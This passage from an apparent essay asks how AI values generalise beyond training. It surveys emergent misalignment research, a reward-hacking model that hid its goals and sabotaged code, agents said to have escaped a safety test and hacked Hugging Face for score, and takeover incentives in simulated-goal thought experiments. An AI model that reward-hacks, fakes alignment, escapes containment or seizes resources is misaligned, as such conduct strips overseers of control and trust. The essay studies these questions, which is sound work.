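Genuine concern for another AI model would be a good example of a value extending to an unfamiliar kind of thing. But Cassel and colleagues call what they observed *apparent* regard, because they can't show that the models acted for the sake of the other model's welfare. Developers train these models to be kind to upset users, and a message from a distressed assistant reads much like one from a distressed user, so it might simply trigger the same response.

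### From bad code to bad advice

In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved language model to write computer code with security flaws and not disclose them. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a result researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) recounts that the model advised a bored user to try taking random expired medicines. When asked for its favourite historical figure, it chose Hitler.

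Other researchers have produced the effect in many models, sometimes with a very small change to the network. For example, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

The effect is less common than such examples suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only two of the 12 open models tested showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and larger models generally showed more of the effect (a correlation of 0.67). Llama-3.3-70B has only 70 billion, so either size isn't decisive or the two groups of experimenters were counting different things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges mark identical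 answers, so the second explanation is quite possible. Some of what judges count may also reflect a general loss of ability rather than bad intent.

The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later. In most cases where misalignment appeared, the experimenters could avoid it by stopping training early, and the model still kept over 90% of its performance on the task. So a model can learn the narrow task without changing much elsewhere, although it often does change with further training.

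### When a model learns to cheat in training

The researchers in the insecure-code experiment chose bad examples on purpose. A developer is more likely to reward misconduct accidentally, by training a model on coding exercises that it can pass by cheating. At Anthropic, Hubinger and others (2025) took a pretrained model, told it about ways to reward-hack, and trained it on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

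The researchers did not expect the model's other behavior. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about malicious goals, and attempted sabotage when the researchers used it as a coding assistant, including in the code for their own paper. It also pretended to share its developers' aims. Evans, in an interview with Qureshi (2026), says that when a user asked about its goals, the model wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful.

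After the usual safety training, which uses chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests. Evans's own experiments give reason to doubt that such results mean much. Corrective training made his models look almost entirely well behaved, but the misbehavior often came back when prompts resembled the setting where the model had learned it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that attempts to produce the effect outside Anthropic's own training environments had inconsistent results.

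A later Anthropic study had quite a different result. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst exercises they could find. It cheated freely on tests, but away from tests and graders it was no worse than ordinary Claude. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It would do these things only if the experimenters told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

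Hacker Opus learned to misbehave only when someone was grading it. This limit seems to have been easy to learn, probably because the model already had a clear concept of being graded and because most of its other training had taught it to behave well. This suggests that a value with a restriction, such as "only in this valley", is not always harder to learn than a value without one.

People dispute whether ordinary models work like this. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* that a model that always pursued reward would be far more annoying and less useful in daily work than current models. A commenter replies that this argument relies too heavily on one person's experience, and that other people have had worse experiences.

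### A wider value or a different character?

Evans thinks a model trained on bad code also behaves badly when giving medical advice or discussing politics because the training changes the character it plays. This differs from the view that the model acquires a value, such as harming people, whose scope then grows to cover those subjects. When someone talks to a chatbot, the underlying model is playing the part of an assistant. If training makes this assistant write harmful code, the model has to play a character who would do that. The pretraining data contains many people who are bad in general but hardly any who are malicious only when writing code, so the model plays a generally bad character. In OpenAI's repetition of the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

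This is the length-weighted prior at work, with pretraining supplying the code in which a broadly wicked character is short to describe.

Evans's group tested the idea with training data that contained no misconduct. They collected 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer, that are true of Hitler but don't mention him or politics. After training on these, the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler. When the experimenters asked it about politics, it talked about reclaiming territory for Germany. The same method worked with American presidents, including some obscure ones.

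The 90 facts did not mention German territory, and nobody rewarded the model for wanting it, so in a loose sense the model's values extended to something outside its fine-tuning. This happened because the model recognised a man it had read about and adopted his goals, not because it broadened a concern from the facts, such as soup, to include Germany.

The two accounts lead us to expect different things outside training. If the value itself widens, the model should come to value things similar to those it already values, as other people's children are similar to one's own. If the character changes, the model will value whatever the new character cares about in the texts the model learned it from. Some of Evans's co-authors trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women, which a widening value about birds could hardly produce.

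Internal measurements fit the second account fairly well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a network's internal activity on each test question before any narrow training, and found that this activity predicted how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. The model's internal state before narrow training therefore helps determine where it later misbehaves. They also tried different training schedules, and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. In the Llama experiment, researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned one. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20% and 25%, depending on the method. The misaligned model seems to have still represented honesty much as before but made less use of it.

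None of this is conclusive, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as still contested. Evans himself points out that networks can learn a bad habit in one area without it spreading to others. He trained a model on mostly normal recipes, but every seafood dish contained something poisonous. The model behaved badly only on topics related to the sea. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when asked about making money in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

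Whether a behavior learned in training extends beyond it also depends on why the model thinks it is doing it. Training a model to write insecure code didn't make it bad in general when users said they needed the code for a cybersecurity class. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker Opus might similarly regard cheating as a reasonable way to get through training, and so have no need to see itself as a villain.

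Behavior can also spread without any value or character behind it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) explains that OpenAI gave high rewards for metaphors about creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Goblins and gremlins then turned up in ordinary answers, which is presumably not evidence that the model cares about them.

Good conduct also spreads beyond the setting where it was learned. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model for honesty, fairness and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone reduced cheating and deception elsewhere, and training without any health or science conversations improved its results on health. The training might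 have widened the model's concern for people, or it might have given the model a better character. The difference may not matter much in daily use, but it would matter in an unfamiliar situation where writers have never said what a good person would do.

### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal safety test escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 钛媒体, they did this to get a high score and carried out more than 17,000 operations without anyone noticing at the time.

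The agents were supposed to deal only with what was inside the test, but they broke into computers outside it because they thought this would raise their score. Whatever their goal was, it extended to things outside the test.

The incident is good evidence that an agent's goals can lead it to act on the host world, but much weaker evidence of what the agents cared about there. They may have wanted a high score for its own sake, or they may have wanted to finish their assigned task and treated the score as the measure of success. Either goal would give them a reason to break into Hugging Face's systems, which mattered to them only as a means. Nothing about the incident suggests that they were concerned for Hugging Face or its users, since a concerned agent would have left them alone.

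The agents also cooperated. Cassel and colleagues mention the incident as a reason to study regard between AI models, but say it is unclear whether such regard had anything to do with the cooperation. Agents with the same goal and the same obstacle have a reason to work together even if they don't care about one another.

The agents were responding to a test they were taking, not to someone who might reward them later, so the theory of distant incentives isn't needed to explain their behavior either.

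### Skills learned in a simulated world

Skills can also carry over from a simulated environment to the world outside. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a case in which the Qwen Team trained a language model to act as an environment for other agents. The model reads the history of an exercise and an agent's latest action, then predicts what would happen next, such as the results of a web search or the output of a command. It learned this from more than ten million records of agents working in seven kinds of real environments.

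Other agents then practised in environments simulated by these predictions. The team could make the practice harder, for example by having the simulated search engine hide the answer or return only part of it, so that an agent had to keep looking. These agents improved substantially on WideSearch, a test of searching for information, and on two tests of using software tools. The team reports that this practice produced better agents than training in real environments alone.

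An agent that learned to keep searching when a simulated search engine gave partial results could do the same with a real one, because real search engines also give partial results. The agent didn't need to judge whether the simulated engine was real. The simulator had learned from records of real environments, so what worked in simulation was likely to work in real environments too.

We can't tell from these results what the agents cared about, because an agent that wanted to give its user a correct answer would search as well as one that wanted a high mark. To compare how skills and values carry over, we need a case where the same training taught both, and Hacker Opus comes closest. Astral Codex Ten observes that the skills models learn on automatically graded tasks clearly carry over to ordinary use, since companies wouldn't otherwise bother with such training. But the willingness to cheat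 that Hacker Opus learned on these tasks mostly didn't extend beyond graded tasks. This fits the view that values carry over less well than skills, which was fortunate in this case. The model trained on insecure code is evidence against that view, because its misconduct extended far beyond its training tasks.

### Models that have read about everything

When a language model shows concern for something it was never rewarded for caring about, its training text has usually covered that thing already. That text discusses children, countries, companies, graders, the training of AI systems, and whether we live in a simulation. The creature in the valley is in a different position, because it has never heard of the host world.

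Evans's group asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Anthropic probably never intended to reward this. Claude seems to have come to favour a company, which is part of the world outside its training environment. But Claude has read a great deal about Anthropic, including that Anthropic made it, so this bias doesn't show that a value can extend to something the model had never encountered.

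Whether pretraining belongs to a model's training environment depends on which behaviour we mean. Pretraining corrects the model's predictions, many of which are about the host world, but it doesn't reward the model for helping or harming anyone there. Suppose the valley had a library of stories about the owners' children, and selection favoured creatures that could recite them. If one of these creatures later wanted to feed a host-world child, its concern for the valley's young might have spread to that child, or it might have picked up the storytellers' concern along with the stories.

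The same difficulty affects evidence of bad values. People have written a lot about machines that cheat their makers, so a model that schemes may be imitating a character from its training text. Leaving a subject out of the later training doesn't remove the problem. Evans's group kept politics out of the 90 facts, but the model still expressed Hitler's politics, which it had learned in earlier training.

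Researchers can invent things that no one has written about, such as the 52 reward model flaws or the European regulation. But the model has to learn about an invented thing before it can respond to it, and the explanation will use concepts the model already has. For example, the model had to learn that reward models rate omelettes higher if they contain chocolate, but it already had the concept of a high rating.

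The CoinRun agent avoided this problem because it had read nothing, but it hardly cared about anything. Language models behave much more as if they care about things, largely because they have read about the world outside their training exercises.

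## Can designers choose how far an agent's values extend?

People who build agents have opposite reasons for wanting to control how far an agent's values extend. Some want an agent to care only about what happens inside its simulated world, or before its episode ends, because it would then have little reason to interfere with anything else. Others want to train an agent to be kind in a simulation and then use it outside, so they need its kindness to extend beyond the simulation.

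### A goal with nothing outside in it

Suppose some engineers need a bridge. They simulate a river, let an agent build across it, and plan to copy out the finished design by hand. The simulation has a state s at each step, and a fixed rule f gives the next state from the present one and the agent's action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The engineers choose a starting state s₀ and a last step n. They define the agent's goal as a high value of U(sₙ), where U might be the load the bridge can carry. The computer and the room around it don't appear in this definition.

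The definition is still ambiguous. The final state sₙ could be whatever the computer's memory holds at the end, or it could be the state that follows from s₀ and the agent's actions under the rule f. On a working computer these are the same. But an agent that cares about the memory could write a stronger bridge directly into it, if it found a way. An agent that cares about what follows from the rule would gain nothing by doing so, just as 7 + 5 is still 12 if someone writes 13 on the blackboard.

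A careful definition therefore removes the reason to tamper with the memory, but the agent could still have a use for the computer. With more processors, it could compare more designs before each move. If someone switches the machine off at step 500, it can't choose the remaining moves. Carlsmith quotes a general version of this worry from Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* They expect an AI system to have many preferences, at least one of them open-ended. Such a system can always do slightly better, or make success slightly more certain, by using more matter and energy. An agent that cares only about a simulated bridge fits this description if a stronger bridge is always better.

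The engineers can respond by limiting what the agent has to gain. Suppose U gives a score of 1 to any bridge that carries ten tonnes, and the agent expects to score 0.98 by doing the work. If it tries to seize the data centre, it scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if the engineers catch it, so the attempt is worth making only if the chance of success is above 98%. If the goal also subtracts 0.01 for the effort of a takeover, the chance has to be above 99%. If it subtracts 0.02, the agent gains nothing from a takeover even if success is certain.

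A deadline has a similar effect. Carlsmith notes that shorter-term goals are less likely to give an agent a reason to seek power, because the power won't have time to be useful. For example, if an agent has an hour to build a bridge, seizing a data centre won't help if that takes a week.

But time and effort have to be measured in the host world. A deadline of step n doesn't limit how much time passes outside the simulation. An agent that controlled the computer could pause the simulation at step 500, spend fifty years collecting processors, and still finish the bridge by step n. So the engineers need to set the deadline by a clock outside the simulation and measure effort in electricity or processor time. If they define these limits by a meter reading, the agent may have a reason to tamper with the meter. The goal was supposed to refer only to things inside the simulation, but it now also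 refers to several things outside it, though only as limits.

The limits also do little to deter an agent if a takeover is easy. If the agent in the example had a 99.9% chance of success and the takeover took no effort, it would seize the data centre for a gain of 0.019. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that a takeover would be very easy for the AI. He doesn't think we should assume this, especially about systems of intermediate ability.

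All this assumes that engineers can give an agent the goal they have written down. Training doesn't do that reliably, and a system may come to care about what happens after its episodes even if nothing that happened then ever affected its reward.

Carlsmith thinks systems with short-term goals could still do a lot of useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour or helping with safety research. Companies will also want results that take years. He sees much less commercial demand for a system that cares about every future galaxy.

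### Growing up in a box

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), also known as *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jake Cannell proposes to develop altruistic AI by testing it in simulation sandboxes, or *simboxes*. These are sealed simulated worlds where designers can safely watch what an untested agent does. His plan needs good values to carry over from the simbox to the world outside it.

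The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones would look like Minecraft, and the most advanced like a realistic fantasy world. The agents inside would have magic instead of technology. They would show how inventive they are by working out how the magic behaves, and spells could stand in for dangerous inventions such as nuclear weapons. The agents would have no concept of a computer or a simulation. Cannell thinks a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would at best become a philosopher like Plato, and more likely a farmer, so he isn't worried about agents working out how to escape.

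Human judges inspect the agents' thoughts and score their altruism, but the agents are never rewarded based on the scores. The agents also don't know about the judges, so they can't behave well to impress them.

Religion could spoil this. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness after death has an instrumental reason to be kind, and the judges couldn't easily tell how it would behave otherwise. Cannell therefore wants worlds whose inhabitants don't believe in a last judgement, or believe in one that has nothing to do with altruism. (He remarks that if our own world is a simbox, it seems poorly designed in this respect.)

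The most promising agents face a final choice. The winner of a long struggle gains enough magic either to sacrifice its own life to revive everyone else with lasting power, or to rule forever to their detriment. Designers can also copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would like to live in.

Cannell's agents start out selfish. They seek *empowerment*, roughly the ability to influence their own future, because this helps them learn almost anything. They have to predict their companions to get on with them, so they build a model of what others want. The designers then have to connect this model to the agent's motives without knowing where in the network the model will form.

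Cannell thinks evolution solved a similar problem with crude innate detectors. A newborn's face detector responds to little more than a smiley-like pattern, but that is enough to pick out the part of the brain that is learning to recognise real faces. Designers could build in a similar detector to locate the agent's model of other people's wishes.

### When the companions are human

Under Cannell's proposal, most agents would never leave the simulation. Designers would take the design that did best there and use it to train one more agent in the real world, so a project that needed N training runs would need N + 1. He reserves full transfer, in which the trained agent itself leaves the simulation, for agents whose promise is high compared with the risk.

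The last agent grows up among humans, so they are part of its training environment, and its concern for them doesn't have to extend from concern for anyone else. But the designers are relying on the design to work the same way twice. It produced agents that came to care about simulated villagers, and it must now produce one that comes to care about the humans it grows up with. An agent that grew up in the simbox and then left it would face a harder problem, because its existing concern for villagers would have to extend to humans.

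The detector is one thing that could fail. Cannell suggests that designers train agents in a simulated world, find the circuits that represent what others want, trim them, and build them into later agents. A detector made this way responds to the wishes of the villagers in that world. If it doesn't respond to ours, the last agent may attach its altruism to something else, or stay selfish. Cannell cites imprinting in animals as a similar process that can go wrong when an animal's early surroundings are unusual.

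An agent's companions may also be too similar to it. Cannell estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at once, but only if the agents shared most of their skills, concepts and memories. An agent could be kind to near-copies of itself without being kind to humans.

Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) says that a small village is probably enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources may also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. A world that seems to have room for planet-sized computers avoids this problem, but its designers would probably have to shut it down when an agent tried to build one.

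The review also describes a case that ordinary tests would miss. Suppose an agent loves everything it classifies as human, and it classifies correctly in every test that is easy to run. Now suppose you are thinking of uploading your mind, so that a computer runs a copy of it. The agent might help you and leave you alone until you were satisfied that the copy was accurate. But if it had learned to look virtuous as well as to be kind, it might talk you into accepting a bad copy.

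The agents' ignorance creates a further difficulty. Cannell says that an agent from a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality, and would have no more reason to accept ours than we would to accept a world with four dimensions of space. That is reassuring while the agent stays in the simbox, but an agent that leaves in person may have trouble recognising humans as people. It would also learn that its old companions were programs. The designers couldn't test its reaction to leaving, the step that matters most, without ending the secrecy that makes the altruism scores reliable.

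The plan is also a poor fit for current AI systems. Cannell doubted that the networks behind language models, as they existed in 2022, would reach human-level intelligence, and he warned against giving an untested agent access to the internet's knowledge. Pretraining gives current models much of that knowledge, so developers would have to start again with a different kind of system to build agents that know as little as Cannell wants. The reviewer expected simboxes to fail by default, because computing costs would either make them uncompetitive or lead developers to release agents after too little testing.

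### Training on diamonds

Alex Turner's proposal does without the hidden world and trains the agent around the real objects it should value. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he describes how an AI might come to value diamonds and go on valuing them after it became very intelligent. He chose diamonds to avoid arguments about what humans value. (The AI in his story kills everyone, which he considers acceptable for the purposes of the exercise.)

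In Turner's proposal, the agent starts as a pretrained network that already has a concept of a diamond. It learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, then moves around the real world and gets reward for approaching diamonds. The trainers sometimes replace the diamond with something else and penalise the agent for approaching it. Turner wants them to do this early, before the agent knows about its training and could fake its preferences. The table shows which mistakes his examples would correct.

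| What the agent might have come to want | Test object that would correct it |
|---|---|
| Any object | Five chairs |
| Any gem | A sapphire |
| Shiny white things | A shiny white object that isn't a diamond |
| Small things | A small object that isn't a diamond |
| To be near diamonds | None of these |
| To see diamonds | None of these |
| More diamonds to exist, wherever they are | None of these |

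The tasks then get harder, from walking to a diamond, to winning simulated games of chess, to solving increasingly difficult mazes in the real world. The tasks vary but each ends with a diamond, so Turner expects training to strengthen the diamond motive most. The trainers also offer gambles, penalising the agent for taking two certain diamonds and rewarding it for taking a 50% chance of five, which teaches it to care about the expected number of diamonds.

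Eventually the agent understands its own training. If it still mainly wants diamonds by then, it will protect that goal, because losing it would mean fewer diamonds. Turner expects it to keep some other motives too, such as a liking for power and games. He considers it extremely hard to build an agent that cares only about maximising diamonds, and he isn't trying to do so.

Nate Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that training on diamonds alone would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. To make it intelligent, trainers would have to reward it for thinking, which would promote other goals, such as understanding the world. The diamond motive itself would probably be a mix of desires for things correlated with diamonds, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. These occur together in training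 but might not once the agent was powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted.

Soares also thinks the result depends on how the agent settles conflicts between its motives. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people who are out of sight, or might decide that they care too much about people in front of them. Reflection can therefore widen a value or narrow it, and we can't predict which from the value's original strength.

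Turner answers that he doesn't mind if the agent also wants to understand the world. The correlates are one of his main worries, but he thinks trainers can deal with them. He agrees that reflection needs more serious study, though he expects goal-guarding to preserve the diamond value. But an agent guards whatever it already values, so one that had learned to value glitter instead of diamonds would preserve that value just as carefully.

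Soares and Turner also differ about how much a stray motive matters. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to each diamond and 0.1 to each piece of glitter, and the material for one diamond makes 100 pieces of glitter. That material is worth 10 to the agent as glitter and 0.9 as a diamond. If the agent simply adds up value, it will make only glitter. If its motives instead bargain and divide the material according to their weights, 90% of it will go to diamonds. Soares expects something like the first result. Turner's story ends with a bargain, so he can tolerate some stray motives.

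Turner leaves open what happens if an agent that thinks it is a robot discovers that it is running on a server farm. Wanting to be near diamonds would then have no obvious meaning, because a program spread over several buildings has no single location. Wanting more diamonds to exist would still mean the same thing, but the test objects in the table don't make it any more likely that the agent has this value.

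### More kinds of fork

Turner's sapphire is an edge case, a situation close to the boundary of what the agent should value. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026) proposes using many more edge cases, especially for decisions that could be disastrous.

The post compares learning values to learning to recognise forks. If a network's training includes forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but falls between those examples. A fork with two or six tines is outside the training range in one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside it. Training a chatbot and hoping it will run the world well is more like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

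Developers could therefore generate training scenarios about the decisions they fear. In one, a user argues convincingly that the system must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the system realises that it could influence people to run the world in a way that nearly all of them would prefer. Developers should also vary details that don't matter. The post cites a 2016 project on robot flight in which varying the walls, lighting and furniture in a simulation greatly improved how well the robot flew in the real world.

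In one edge case, an otherwise flawless system might notice that humans are only a tiny fraction of the *moral patients* (beings whose welfare matters morally) it could help. Developers can train it on such cases, but first they have to decide what they want it to do. Humans may get very little of its attention if developers reward equal concern for every being that can suffer, but a system rewarded only for concern for humans may be indifferent to animals, or to other minds like its own.

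Designers could in principle use the method to try to make the valley's creatures care about their host world. They could simulate a second valley that appears to run the first, let the creatures discover it, and favour those that feed the young in both. The real host world would then no longer be the first one the creatures had encountered. But creatures that understood how selection worked might feed the second valley's young only for the sake of their own offspring.

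The post similarly warns that if developers train a system to seek power and then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant, the system may decide, if it reasons well, that this conclusion was a mistake. Nobody seems to know what the "true goal" of such a mixed system would be. The post also suggests that "follow instructions from these people" has sharper boundaries than most moral categories, so it may be easier to extend to new cases.

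### Good enough for the situations it meets

Carlsmith also wants AI systems that follow instructions safely. He accepts that if a superintelligence pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with all its power, the result could be worthless to us. But he doesn't think developers need to build a system whose long-term goals they would trust with that much power.

He relies mainly on motives that apply to actions. A person who refuses to lie will refuse now, even if this means telling five lies later. An AI system that refused in the same way to seize power could be safe without sharing our hopes for the distant future.

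Such a system might also have motives that seem alien to humans. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would, yet they can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those in their training. Carlsmith thinks a system with a mix of alien motives could likewise be safe, provided it behaves safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Developers can help by limiting its opportunities to misbehave. Its satisfaction with what it is allowed to do, its aversion to breaking the rules and its fear of failure must then together outweigh any desire for power.

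By this standard, a creature from the valley could be safe in the host world without caring about anyone there, as long as it refused to harm or deceive people. Carlsmith's approach requires much less than shared values, but the creature would still have to recognise us as people for its refusal to cover us.

He also admits that a system with a long-term goal might find a route to power that its refusals don't rule out. Strange motives, he concedes, are harder to predict in new situations, and they have to work the first time failure would be catastrophic. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in systems smarter than we are.

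Turner similarly argues that an AI's values don't have to be good in every situation. He imagines a man who is kind except in one holiday house, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to change, because what happens there conflicts with his other values. An agent that was indifferent to humans only outside its training environment would have no such reason to stay in that environment, unless something else it valued gave it one.
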